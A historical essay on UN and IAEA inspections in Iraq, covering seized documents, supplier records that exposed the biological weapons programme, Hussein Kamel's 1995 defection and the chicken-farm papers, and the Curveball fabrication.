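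The team also needed to get the documents' contents out of Iraq's reach before Iraq could take the documents back. The confiscation on Monday showed how quickly that could happen. The two progress reports were safe once they were out of the country, whatever happened to the papers in the car park. Photographs and photocopies made on the spot also offered some protection, as long as the team could keep the film.

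### The calls to Washington

During the siege the inspectors also sent information out by satellite telephone, which embarrassed the UN. On 30 September an UNSCOM spokesman confirmed that for the first two days they had briefed the US State Department by phone on the documents' contents. When UN officials in New York found out, they ordered the inspectors to stop. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (1991) reports that officials spent most of 30 September avoiding a direct answer. Ekéus said that such briefings "may be understandable under the circumstances", but were not the procedure. The Secretary-General's spokesman said that the briefings, if they had taken place, were "regrettable and improper".

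Iraq had been saying all week that the team was a front for the United States and that Kay worked for the CIA. Kay denied it, and the Security Council rejected the charge. But 27 of the 44 inspectors were American. Kelley puts the American share of the raids at about 90 per cent, perhaps because he counts only the people who entered the buildings. He also writes that nearly all the American inspectors in the Action Team's early inspections came from intelligence units of the US Department of Energy. They were therefore members of the American intelligence community, though not of the CIA, so Iraq had reason to question whom they answered to.

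Washington would have learned much of this anyway, because the Action Team sent its findings to UNSCOM in New York, which routinely passed them to the five permanent members of the Security Council. The calls were damaging because they went around the UN. Inspectors had the status of international civil servants while serving on a team, and Tucker notes that they were instructed not to seek or accept orders from any government. The papers also named foreign companies that had sold to Iraq. UNSCOM's policy was to give those names only to the governments concerned, and Ekéus worried about tainting firms whose goods had nothing to do with weapons. He could not follow that policy if members of his team were reading the papers to one government over the telephone.

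The harm the episode did to the inspectors is hard to measure. Iraq had been obstructing them since May and would surely have continued, but from then on it could cite a proven case whenever it called them spies. According to Kelley, the irreparable damage came later, when UNSCOM let some missile inspectors use inspections to plant sensors unrelated to their mandate.

The inspectors had good reason to phone out what they had read, because Iraq might have seized the papers again that night. But if they had read the same pages to Vienna or New York, the information would have been just as safe and Iraq would have had no grounds for complaint. An inspection team therefore needs to decide before a raid who will receive the copies, and choose a recipient that is not a party to the dispute.

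### The trading companies, 2003

Seized documents can also help the party under suspicion. In early 1992 the IAEA's tenth team searched a state factory complex where UNSCOM said Iraq might have hidden an underground reactor for making plutonium. The team found no such reactor, and the documents it collected did not support the claim.

This mattered far more eleven years later, when the United States was preparing to invade and argued that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. As evidence it pointed to Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which it said were rotors for gas centrifuges. Inspectors asked to see the records of the Baghdad trading company that had invited bids for the tubes. The company let two of them copy whatever they liked from its files, asking only that they use paper and toner sparingly because both were scarce under the embargo. Kelley reports that the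 specifications exactly matched the casing of an Italian rocket, the Medusa, and that the tubes were much cheaper than the United States had claimed. The IAEA also had Iraq's design documents, procurement records and minutes of committee meetings. It found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but copying a rocket.

The nuclear inspectors then arrived without warning at other trading companies that leaks to the American press had linked to nuclear purchases. They searched the companies one after another over several days, with forensic specialists from France and the American nuclear laboratories, and brought their own copiers and generators in case the Iraqis cut the power. The searches caught the Iraqis off guard, because they were used to visits to factories and test sites, but they cooperated because they expected the files to clear them. The inspectors traced the suspicious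 transactions and found that none was nuclear. Some ring magnets, for instance, were for loudspeakers. UNMOVIC's missile, chemical and biological teams had declined to join the search.

The French specialists had advised against reading the computer files in the offices. An investigator who does so usually needs the staff to explain the filing system, and the staff can see which words he searches for. Instead the team made two bit-by-bit copies of each hard drive and took one away to study over the following weeks. It left the other with the National Monitoring Directorate, in a container under an IAEA seal.

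The team also computed a digital fingerprint of each drive, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. If inspectors had doctored their copy to incriminate Iraq, Iraq could have shown it by checking the copy against the fingerprint. The fingerprint also protected the inspectors from false claims of tampering. It could not show whether someone had deleted files before the inspectors arrived.

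Kelley had worked on the Iraqi file for years and had little respect for the American case, but the American-led search after the invasion confirmed that Iraq had no nuclear programme in 2002 and 2003. The trading records alone could not have proved this, since another company might have been buying centrifuge parts elsewhere. They were persuasive because the accusers had named particular purchases, and the files showed what each one was for.

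The searches ended in early March 2003, when the threat of war forced the teams to leave. After the invasion, FBI agents found hard drives under IAEA seals at the National Monitoring Directorate and asked the IAEA what they were. The IAEA explained that the drives were its property and should go back to Vienna, but the Americans never returned them.

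## Records held by suppliers: how the biological weapons programme was detected

The trading-company files that cleared Iraq in 2003 were kept in Baghdad offices, where officials could have removed them before inspectors arrived. But sellers also keep records of their sales. In 1994 and 1995 UNSCOM used evidence from Iraq's suppliers to disprove Iraq's claim that it had never tried to make biological weapons, without a defector from the programme or a seized file describing it.

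Iraq said that it had destroyed the documents on its weapons programmes, and it kept changing its account of the programmes. UNSCOM therefore asked the governments of supplier countries for details of sales to Iraq. It complained in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), dated 10 April, that this had taken "considerable periods of time". The companies and their governments were outside custodians, third parties holding records that the inspected party cannot alter.

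Iraq said that between 1986 and autumn 1990, ten people at Salman Pak had done basic military research on three kinds of bacteria, including those that cause anthrax and botulism, and had produced ten papers. The lack of middle managers on the staff list had already made UNSCOM suspicious, but a group of ten might not need any, so UNSCOM had to find signs of work on a larger scale.

### The missing 17 tons

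Growth medium is food for bacteria. A hospital laboratory uses a little of it to grow the bacteria in a patient's sample until there are enough to identify. A weapons plant can use the same material to grow bacteria in bulk, in tanks called fermenters.

Late in 1994, according to the Middle East Policy Council, a Washington institute, UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had imported tons of it. The buyer was the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID), part of the ministry that ran the arms industry. Iraq acknowledged the purchase and said that TSMID had been buying for the Ministry of Health. UNSCOM then drew up a material balance:

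| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Medium that TSMID imported in 1988 | about 39,000 kg |
| Medium that inspectors found in storage | about 22,000 kg |
| Remainder to explain | about 17,000 kg |
| Declared use by all Iraqi hospitals | under 200 kg a year |
| Time the remainder would have lasted them | more than 80 years |

UNSCOM considered Iraq's figures for hospital use imprecise, but they hardly affect the conclusion that Iraq had bought far more growth medium than its hospitals needed. If the hospitals had used ten times as much as Iraq declared, 17 tons would still have lasted more than eight years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five. At the declared rate, the hospitals could have used about one ton of the 39 tons before the guarantee ran out.

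The estimate of total imports also changed as information came in. In late February 1995, UN officials put it at 33 tons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Concealing Biological Arms Effort, U.N. Says*. Iraqi leaders privately said 37, and UNSCOM's April report gave nearly 39. Even 33 tons is more than 160 times what the hospitals used in a year. UN officials calculated that this amount could feed up to 3.3 tons of bacteria. At that rate, the missing 17 tons could have fed up to about 1.7 tons.

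### A mistake and a riot

Iraq said the order had been a one-off mistake. The quantity alone could not rule that out, because an official could have added a zero by accident. UNSCOM therefore also looked at how the medium was packaged and which types TSMID had bought.

Medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospital laboratories normally buy it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg. TSMID's came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. At the declared rate of use, the smallest drum would have supplied all the country's hospitals for about six weeks. Hospitals also need many types of medium, whereas TSMID had bought only a few in bulk. It had not bought the types hospitals use most, but those it did buy were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum, which Iraq admitted its military had studied.

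An official who wrongly placed an industrial order might get both too much growth medium and oversized drums, so the quantity and the packaging are not quite independent evidence. The types of medium are harder to explain as an accident, because the error would have to have involved the types that fed the bacteria the military was researching.

The error would also have had to happen more than once. UNSCOM had information that Iraq bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, and it found evidence in Iraq of more supplies in large packages. The Ministry of Health kept buying its usual small amounts through its own import division. TSMID bought 2¼ tons of two media, and only months later the ministry ordered a few kilograms of the same two, which makes little sense if TSMID's purchase was for the ministry.

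Iraq claimed that it had sent the 17 tons of growth medium to hospitals around the country in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed it, along with all the paperwork, in the uprisings after the Gulf War. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. No one had sent the looted hospitals replacements either, though tons of the same medium were in storage in good condition. UN officials told the Los Angeles Times that the excuses were "lame" and "a joke".

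Iraq produced documents to show that a Ministry of Health store had received the growth medium and passed some of it on to regional health centres. It later admitted that it had "recreated" these documents, and said the originals had all been destroyed, misplaced or lost. But it could not alter the records of a foreign company that had sold it 39 tons of the medium in drums.

### Al Hakam

UNSCOM's suspicions about where Iraq could have used the medium centred on Al Hakam, a fermentation plant in the desert about 80 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. Inspectors had first visited the plant in August 1991. Iraq said it had built Al Hakam to make single-cell protein, an animal feed made of dried microbes. Tucker reports that Iraq also claimed to make a bacterial pesticide there.

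The building had expensive features that a feed factory does not need. Fine filters cleaned the air entering and leaving the animal house. Iraq said the filters stopped animal diseases from spreading, but UNSCOM thought they made more sense if the staff planned to infect the animals. A potential supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratory building. Iraq denied this. When UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan, Iraq said it had lost that page.

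Iraq had also built Al Hakam in great secrecy. It could not produce any public announcement of what it now called one of the world's largest single-cell protein plants, and no foreign contractor or supplier had ever visited. When Iraq bought a fermenter for the plant, it stated on the end-user certificate, the form declaring where goods will go, that it would install it at another site under a different organisation.

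TSMID had also bought a spray dryer in 1989, which could turn a slurry of bacteria into a dry powder with particles of one to ten thousandths of a millimetre. A pesticide powder has to settle on crops, but particles this small stay in the air, where people can breathe them deep into their lungs. Tucker places the dryer on Al Hakam's pesticide line, while the United Nations report records Iraq's claim that it bought the dryer for a pesticide project at Salman Pak. Iraq may have moved the dryer or owned more than one. The particle size contradicts the pesticide explanation at either site.

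Iraq mentioned the Salman Pak project only after UNSCOM showed it evidence that TSMID had bought four filling machines, which can put liquid into bottles or into bombs. Iraq then said that bombing had destroyed all four at Salman Pak. But it had previously declared that it moved all the equipment out before the air war and lost none there. It also presented no scrap from the machines.

Individually, the filters and the dryer have innocent explanations, because a government can overspend on a building or buy the wrong machine. Orders that Iraq denied and a supplier confirmed are harder to explain. The most serious was TSMID's attempt to order particular virulent strains of anthrax. Iraq flatly denied it, but the potential supplier, which had little reason to invent an enquiry that embarrassed it, confirmed it to UNSCOM.

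By the spring of 1995, UNSCOM had 16 cameras at Al Hakam. They could show what the plant was making then, but not what it had made before the war, so the inspectors had to work that out from purchases. In *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks* (1998), UNSCOM attributes its finding on Al Hakam to a combination of methods, including the balance for growth medium, study of the equipment, outside experts, site visits and interviews with Iraqi staff.

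### The view from Saddam Hussein's meetings

In its April report, UNSCOM wrote that Iraq had obtained, or tried to obtain, everything it needed to produce biological warfare agents, and that there was a "high risk" that it had used some of the material for that purpose. UNSCOM did not state that Iraq had made biological weapons.

Saddam Hussein recorded his meetings with advisers, and American-led forces captured many of the records in 2003. On 5 February 1995 he and his senior officials mainly discussed the biological file, according to the Wilson Center archive's summary of *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995). They considered how Ekéus might interpret it and how the UN might react.

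At a later meeting on 2 May, three weeks after UNSCOM's report, the man leading the briefing said that "we did actually produce biological weapons", that the imported material had been for that purpose, and that UNSCOM's conclusion was correct. The Wilson Center's transcript, *Saddam Hussein Meeting with the Revolutionary Council* (1995), identifies speakers only by number, but this man answers when Saddam calls on "Comrade Tariq", so he is almost certainly Tariq Aziz.

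Aziz compared the ministry's 200 kilograms a year with the 37 tons Iraq had bought, and he saw why the claim of a mistake would fail. UNSCOM knew that Iraq had built a large military programme with few resources and no outside help, so he thought nobody would believe that such competent officials had bought 37 tons by accident.

Aziz also described how UNSCOM had obtained evidence even though Iraqi staff had worked "26 hours in a 24-hour period" after 1991 to erase everything. UNSCOM had more or less closed the biological file when it learned the full size of the purchase in the autumn of 1994. Saddam remarked that the inspectors could learn about these materials faster than about other things because Iraq had bought them from the West. Aziz agreed, but said that the information had reached UNSCOM in pieces.

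*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of the captured records, describes a meeting that May, probably the same one. Aziz wanted to admit that Iraq had once had a biological weapons programme. He did not expect this to satisfy Washington, but he thought it would help France and Russia. Both wanted to ease the embargo and had found in UNSCOM's report "a large gap they could not fight". Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, preferred not to mention that Iraq had put germs into weapons. He suggested asking the specialists for a way to settle the question of the 17 tons.

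Kamel treated the gap in the balance as a bookkeeping problem that a better story might solve. An inspected party that knows the size of the gap can try to invent losses to match it, as Iraq had already done by blaming the riots.

### The admission of July 1995

Iraq delayed admitting to the programme. In mid-May it told UNSCOM's deputy chairman that it could settle the biological questions, but only after UNSCOM agreed that all the other files were closed. When Ekéus brought specialists to Baghdad at the end of the month, the Iraqis refused to discuss biology with them. Aziz told Ekéus that Iraq would be ready to do so in late June if the prospects for ending the embargo looked good by then.

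On 20 June, Ekéus reported in the United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) that UNSCOM's biological work was still blocked. Supporting governments had meanwhile sent more documents that strengthened its case. But he also gave Iraq part of what it wanted by writing that the remaining doubts about missiles and chemical weapons were no longer significant for judging whether it had met the cease-fire terms in those areas. Biology was now the main obstacle.

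On 1 July Ekéus announced that Iraq had disclosed information about its biological programme, including the whereabouts of the 17 tons, according to Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995). Iraq now admitted having an offensive programme but denied loading any germs into weapons. The admission matched the evidence UNSCOM had already shown Iraq, but the suppliers' records contained no information about whether Iraq had loaded germs into weapons.

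American intelligence analysts later concluded in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, quoted in a US Senate report of 2004, that Iraq had admitted the programme only after UNSCOM confronted it with "irrefutable evidence of excessive growth media procurement". The recording of 2 May supports them, but it also shows that Aziz was thinking about the embargo. UNSCOM had disbelieved Iraq for months. Iraq confessed once that disbelief was delaying the end of the embargo, which it badly wanted, and its friends on the Security Council could no longer defend Iraq.

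Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders were trapped, because further revelations made the lifting of sanctions less likely and continued denial kept sanctions in place. Confessing to what the inspectors could already prove was a way to limit the damage.

### Where suppliers' records run out

A material balance shows that something is missing, but not what became of it. Iraq might have used the 17 tons of medium to grow bacteria, hidden it or thrown it away, and nobody ever fully accounted for it. Even after Iraq declared how much anthrax and botulinum toxin it had made, UNSCOM thought the true amounts could be two to four times higher.

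UNSCOM did close some balances. By April 1995 it had accounted for all 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had imported. For VX, a nerve agent, Iraq told UNSCOM where it had buried one of the three main ingredients. Inspectors found the chemical in samples from the pits, which were roughly the right size for the declared quantity. UNSCOM could close both balances because the missing items had left remains to count or test, but growth medium leaves none once bacteria have eaten it.

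The method also works only for goods that an outsider has counted. UNSCOM could check the munitions Iraq declared against the records of supplier governments, but could not be sure that Iraq had declared all its munitions. Goods that Iraq made itself left no foreign invoice. *Sanctions with Inspectors* cites a CIA finding, made after the invasion, that Iraq had hidden its Scud propellant records because they would have shown that it had been making its own oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn.

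A supplier's genuine records may still contain the customer's lies. The seller of Al Hakam's fermenter could prove the sale, but its paperwork gave the wrong destination. Similarly, a cloud provider's bills could show how much computing an AI company had bought, but the company's description of the work might be false.

Getting records from suppliers was also slow. Iraq bought the medium in 1988, but UNSCOM learned how much only in late 1994, more than three years after its inspectors first visited Al Hakam. In April 1995 it was still waiting for several countries to answer questions about missile parts. After Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, Iraq stopped denying that it had put germs into weapons. Documents had also confirmed Al Hakam's purpose by June 1996, when UNSCOM destroyed the plant with explosives.

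## Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995

On 20 June 1995, seven weeks before Hussein Kamel fled Iraq, Rolf Ekéus told the Security Council that UNSCOM had nearly finished its work on missiles and chemical weapons, two of its three subjects. In the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of that date, he wrote that the remaining doubts did not "present a pattern consistent with efforts to conceal" banned weapons. UNSCOM was confident that Iraq no longer had any significant capability in either field, and that its own monitoring would detect an attempt to rebuild one.

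Ekéus had grounds for this. UNSCOM had destroyed more than 28,000 chemical munitions and 480,000 litres of chemical agents, and it believed it had traced every Scud missile that Iraq had imported. He acknowledged that nobody could verify every item, because Iraq had fought wars and destroyed a good deal in secret. Diplomacy also played a part. A later UNSCOM briefing, published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes "an implicit deal" in which Iraq would make a disclosure on biological weapons in return for a positive report. Iraq made that disclosure on 1 July. By October UNSCOM was telling the Council that it had to revise its conclusions on missiles and chemical weapons, because Iraq had deceived it about both.

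### Two weeks in August

Kamel, Saddam Hussein's cousin and son-in-law, was minister of industry and ran the Military Industrialisation Corporation, the state body in charge of the weapons plants. He left Baghdad with his brother and their wives, and Baram (1995) writes in *Turmoil in Iraq* that their convoy of luxury cars crossed into Jordan in less than fifteen minutes. Baram dates the crossing to Tuesday 9 August, but that Tuesday was 8 August, the date UNSCOM gives for Kamel's arrival in Amman.

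He left in the middle of an ultimatum. In July Saddam had threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister had set 31 August as the deadline. Ekéus's October report, a second *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), gives the sequence that followed:

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 August | Iraq gives Ekéus a "full, final and complete" declaration on biological weapons, which denies that it ever put germs into weapons |
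| 7–8 August | Kamel leaves Baghdad and reaches Amman |
| 13 August | Ekéus receives an invitation to return to Baghdad; the letter blames Kamel for hiding information |
| 14 August | Aziz withdraws the deadline |
| 17 August | Iraq admits that it filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents |
| 18–19 August | Iraq admits that it built and tested its own Scud-type engines |
| 20 August | An Iraqi minister sends Ekéus to a chicken farm full of documents |
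| 22 August | Ekéus and the IAEA interview Kamel in Amman |

Iraq gave up several of its largest secrets in the two weeks between Kamel's arrival in Jordan and his first interview with the inspectors. Because he had run the weapons programmes, Baghdad had to assume that he would reveal everything, and an admission made before the inspectors had proof could still pass for cooperation. *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995), an article in the oil-industry newsletter MEES, described the new policy of disclosure as an attempt by Baghdad to cut its losses.

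Iraqi officials explained the reversal by saying that Kamel had ordered technical staff to hide the information and keep it from Aziz. *The Political Scene* (1995), in the same newsletter, called this explanation unconvincing. The recording of 2 May, in which a man who is almost certainly Aziz tells Saddam that Iraq did make biological weapons, shows that it was false. But it let the government admit to four years of lying without implicating its leaders.

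### What Iraq had been hiding

| Subject | Iraq's account until August | What had emerged by December |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | It had made biological agents but put none into weapons | It had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, and deployed them at four places in January 1991 |
| VX nerve agent | Laboratory work from April 1987 to September 1988, which produced 260 kg | Work from at least May 1985 to December 1990, on an industrial scale; Iraq admitted making 3.3 tonnes |
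| Nuclear weapons | It had not mentioned a rushed attempt at a bomb | After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had begun a crash project to make a bomb from reactor fuel |
| Missiles | It had destroyed 89 missiles in secret in 1991 and had not built its own engines | It had destroyed 83, made parts for about 80 engines and flown missiles with chemical warheads |

The bombs and warheads held anthrax, botulinum toxin or aflatoxin, a fungal poison that causes liver cancer. Iraq had previously declared the same munitions as chemical weapons. In May 1995 it had confirmed in writing that it had acquired all the munition types UNSCOM asked about solely for chemical use. The false declaration had helped make its chemical weapons figures add up, so Iraq's admission about biological weapons also reopened questions about its chemical weapons.

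The missile account had balanced for a similar reason. Iraq had added six missiles to the number it claimed to have destroyed, apparently to hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. The suppliers' figures for imported Scuds were correct, but inspectors could not tell from them that Iraq had learned to make engines.

VX worried UNSCOM most. UNSCOM's chemists found evidence of a larger VX programme in the papers from the farm, and Iraq acknowledged it only when the chemists confronted it. A 1989 document proposed a strategic store of a compound one step away from finished VX. Iraq also admitted making 65 tonnes of choline, an ingredient with no other use, enough for about 90 tonnes of VX. It had more than 200 tons of each of two other ingredients. Iraq could not prove what had become of all this, and by October UNSCOM could no longer rule out that some VX remained.

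But nearly everything in the table happened before the spring of 1991. In August 1995 the inspectors recovered documents and some missile parts, but no hidden stock of germs, gas or complete missiles. They now knew that Iraq's declarations were false, but not whether Iraq still had any weapons.

### The boxes at the chicken farm

On 20 August, at the end of his visit, Ekéus complained publicly that Iraq had not handed over a single document to support its new admissions. Shortly afterwards General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, asked him to stop on his way to the airfield at a farm that Rashid said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the team found metal and wooden boxes packed with papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and photographs, along with some banned missile components.

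Published accounts measure the find in pages, boxes or tons. The October report gives "well over half a million pages", UNSCOM's briefing on concealment mentions 150 boxes, and other writers speak of tons. These figures are consistent, since half a million pages in 150 boxes is about 3,300 pages a box, or between six and seven reams, and half a million ordinary sheets weigh about two and a half tonnes. A different UNSCOM briefing, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Documents* (2008), gives "millions of pages". That speaker may have been counting the microfiches, each of which can hold dozens of pages, or speaking loosely. The half-million figure is the safest because it comes from the staff who examined the boxes.

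Who delivered the documents matters more than how many there were. Ekéus, who was at the farm, said Iraqi officials directed him there. Kamel himself told the inspectors that it was a joke to claim the documents had been hidden at his farm. *Selective reading and choice friends* (Asia Times, 2003) instead says that Kamel smuggled tons of documents out of Iraq and that Baghdad released a second set in reply.

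The papers from the farm disproved Iraq's claim that it had destroyed all its records in 1991. Iraq now said that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had told the directors of weapons sites to pack their important documents and give them to the security services, which took them without leaving receipts. One paper from the farm, an order to the Al Atheer bomb plant, showed that a committee was already directing the concealment in April 1991.

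But the collection had large gaps. Most of it concerned nuclear work, and it contained nothing from the headquarters of the Military Industrialisation Corporation or the archives of the Defence Ministry. It also lacked the drawings for assembling a Scud, the recipes for chemical agents, and any useful record of how Iraq had put germs into weapons. The British government's Iraq Inquiry later repeated the phrase "clearly defined gaps" when it summarised UNSCOM's final assessment from 1999.

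Aerial photographs suggested that someone had chosen what the inspectors would find. On 26 July there were about ten shipping containers at the farm. On 9 August, the day after Kamel reached Amman, the containers were gone, trucks were coming and going, and crates stood near where the inspectors later found the documents. The farm manager said that the Special Security Organization, which protected the regime, had detained him that day. UNSCOM thought the agency had gathered papers from several hiding places, kept some and left the rest for Ekéus.

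Iraq said the containers had held potatoes, but photographs from other years showed no containers at the farm at harvest time. UNSCOM admitted that it lacked strong evidence for its own account, and its briefing is unclear about which containers were still there when Ekéus arrived. The photographs could show that objects had moved, but not what was inside them. The gaps in the papers are better evidence, because someone has probably removed files from an archive that covers factories in detail but omits their headquarters.

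### Three hours in Amman

Ekéus stopped in Jordan on his way back to New York and met Kamel there on the evening of 22 August. Maurizio Zifferero, the leader of the IAEA Action Team, came with him, as did Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM, who took notes. UNSCOM's fifteen-page *Note for the File* is an English summary of an interpreter's version of Kamel's Arabic, so its exact wording is weak evidence of what he said.

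The UN relied on its host for an interpreter, who came from the Jordanian royal court. The note does not mention *Der Spiegel*'s story that Kamel had recognised Ekéus's own interpreter as a spy, but that story would explain the arrangement.

Smidovich asked whether the biological weapons and agents had been destroyed, and Kamel answered that nothing remained. He later said that not one missile was left and that he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons. He summed up: "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed."

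Kamel also described what Iraq had kept. The Special Guards, who protected the president, were hiding two Scud launchers, one complete and one in pieces. Computer disks on the nuclear programme were in the same place, and Saddam's son Qusay knew where it was. Nuclear drawings survived on microfiche, the missile blueprints were somewhere safe, and staff of the weapons corporation had taken papers home. When Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles, he said it was "the first step to return to production". He expected the inspectors to face "a new war of searches".

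Hussein Kamel then sent for Major Izzadin al-Majid, an officer who had come to Jordan with him, and the major said that two missile moulds had been hidden on his farm until 1992. He was truthful about the hiding place but disclosed little of what was in it. UNSCOM later established that he had stored production tools and critical parts for home-made Scud engines at his villa from July 1991 to March 1992.

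Some of Kamel's answers were inconsistent or contradicted by other evidence. He said first that Iraq destroyed its biological weapons after the inspectors' visits, then before they came, then in the month they arrived. He thought the VX programme had ended with the Iran–Iraq war in 1988, but the farm papers showed that it ran until the end of 1990. He denied that Iraq had begun a crash nuclear project, though the Iraqi government had just admitted it to the IAEA. He had been in charge of the scientists but was not one himself, and he said twice that he did not remember medical terms.

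Kamel's agreement on other points is weaker evidence than it looks. Ekéus told him that UNSCOM knew Iraq had put biological agents into bombs in December 1990, and Kamel agreed. When asked about missile warheads, Kamel said there had been very few, then said yes when Ekéus suggested 25. Iraq had given Ekéus that figure five days earlier, so Kamel was only confirming it, and a witness who wants to be helpful will often confirm what an interviewer suggests.

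Zifferero used a better technique. He handed Kamel the first page of a document supposedly sent to Kamel by a member of a secret committee. The IAEA had already concluded that it was a forgery, but Zifferero did not say so until Kamel had given his opinion. Kamel called it false at once and pointed to errors in the opening phrase and in the top corner. Because Zifferero already knew the answer, the reply also showed that Kamel was willing to reject a paper that would have damaged Baghdad.

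### The half that officials quoted

UNSCOM kept the note confidential. The October report to the Council said that Ekéus had met Kamel and obtained "useful information", but did not mention Kamel's claim that the weapons were gone. That month, a member of the British parliament asked what the government had learned from the defectors. The minister declined to discuss contacts with other countries and pointed to the UN's reports (Hansard, 1995).

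Seven years later American and British leaders cited Kamel in arguing for war. On 26 August 2002 Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, said that Saddam had resumed his efforts to get nuclear weapons, and that his sources included the testimony of defectors, including Saddam's son-in-law. But Kamel, who died in 1996, had told Zifferero that no nuclear work was continuing, although the blueprints still existed.

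In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had admitted its VX production only after Kamel's defection brought the documents to light. This was true, but Powell left out that Kamel had also reported that the chemical weapons had been destroyed. On 18 March, two days before the invasion, Tony Blair told the House of Commons that Kamel had revealed the crash nuclear programme. In the note, Kamel denies that the programme existed. He may have told Western intelligence officers something else, but nobody has published a record of it.

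*Newsweek* had reported the missing half of the interview in late February. A CIA spokesman called the story untrue, but the note of the interview became public within days.

Ekéus had better reasons than the politicians for setting aside Kamel's assurance. He had reported in June that Iraq was almost clean, and had just learned that he had been too trusting. Kamel's statement about VX did not match the documents. Kamel also admitted that he had no precise information about the launchers, which the Special Guards were hiding. He could reliably say that he had ordered weapons destroyed, but he knew much less about what the Special Guards, a rival organisation, had done with the ones they had taken away.

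A shipment of gyroscopes, which keep missiles on course, was another reason for caution. In an interview for Middle East Quarterly's *Dismantling Saddam's Arsenal*, Ekéus said that the shipment had reached Iraq before August 1995, while Kamel still ran the arms industry. Kamel talked about gyroscopes several times in Amman but did not mention this shipment. In December, in a third *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), UNSCOM reported that it still could not confirm that no VX or weapons suitable for it remained, and asked Iraq for records of their destruction.

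Kamel had conflicting interests. His claim that there were no hidden weapons is more believable because he wanted Western help to overthrow Saddam, and a story about hidden weapons would have served him better. But he had also been responsible for the concealment, and he told Ekéus that he had taken no part in the regime's wrongdoing. The men he named as hiding the launchers included Qusay, a family rival.

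Kamel was probably right about the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Saddam had wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild his programmes while appearing to cooperate with the inspectors, and Kamel had said much the same in 1995. Ekéus could not have known this from a three-hour conversation, so he was right to ask for records. Politicians were wrong to accept the parts of Kamel's evidence that accused Iraq and ignore the parts that cleared it, since both came from the same conversation.

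### Do defectors achieve more than inspectors?

In his August 2002 speech, Cheney said the inspectors had been about to close their files when Kamel defected and began to talk, and that within days they were at the chicken farm. He concluded that the West had often learned more from defections than from inspections.

When Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, UNSCOM was about to close the missile and chemical files, but not the biological one. The British Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* records that on 1 July, more than five weeks before the defection, Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk. The inspectors had obtained that admission with suppliers' records and the pressure of the embargo. After Kamel left, Iraq also admitted putting the agents into weapons.

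Iraqi officials sent Ekéus to the farm two days before he met Kamel, so Cheney was wrong about what led the inspectors there. Kamel may have spoken to others first. Fischer reports in *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime* that Kamel met CIA officials in Jordan, although Kamel denied it. But there is no sign that anything he told them led Ekéus to the boxes.

It is harder to judge whether the inspectors would have found the rest without him. UNSCOM wrote in December 1995 that the disclosures confirmed what it had believed for a considerable time, and had mainly saved it work. That is hard to reconcile with the June report, which had found no sign of a cover-up in the missile and chemical fields. UNSCOM was franker in its final report, included in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). It wrote that Iraq had "very substantially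 misled" the inspectors for four years, and that their favourable conclusions had generally rested on accepting Iraq's declarations at face value. Cheney therefore had a good case on VX and the home-made engines, because the defection brought out in days what inspectors had missed for years.

Kamel's defection could force Iraq to disclose more only because there were inspectors. Iraq was afraid of him because UNSCOM could go to the places he named, question the staff and report to the Security Council, which controlled the embargo. If nobody had been able to act on his information, Baghdad could have called him a traitor and left the boxes of documents where they were. UNSCOM also had the specialists who found the VX evidence among half a million pages. Kamel himself gave the inspectors some of the credit. When he told Smidovich that the biological weapons were gone, he added, "You are very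 effective in Iraq."

### Curveball

From December 1998 until November 2002 the UN had no weapons inspectors in Iraq, and Western governments had to judge defectors' stories without them. The most damaging story came from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and whom American intelligence code-named Curveball. He told German intelligence officers that he had worked on lorries fitted out as mobile germ factories. The Germans largely kept American officers away from him and passed on reports of what he said. In February 2003 Powell presented the story to the Security Council as an eyewitness's account.

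The lorries that the defector known as Curveball described as mobile biological weapons laboratories did not exist. Satellite pictures had already shown a wall across the route they were supposed to take through one building, but analysts had explained it away. UN inspectors visited the site within days of Powell's speech and found no evidence for the story. After the invasion, American investigators learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, at about the time he claimed the work was starting. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had invented the account to help bring down Saddam.

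Kamel and Curveball both had motives to please their listeners, and both gave technical detail, but Kamel's listeners could check more of what he said. They knew he had held the job he described. Experts who had spent four years on Iraq's programmes questioned him face to face and caught some of his errors on the spot. They could also put his claims to the Iraqi government and compare its answers with the farm papers. The Americans who relied on Curveball could do almost none of this, and they doubted a photograph that contradicted him.

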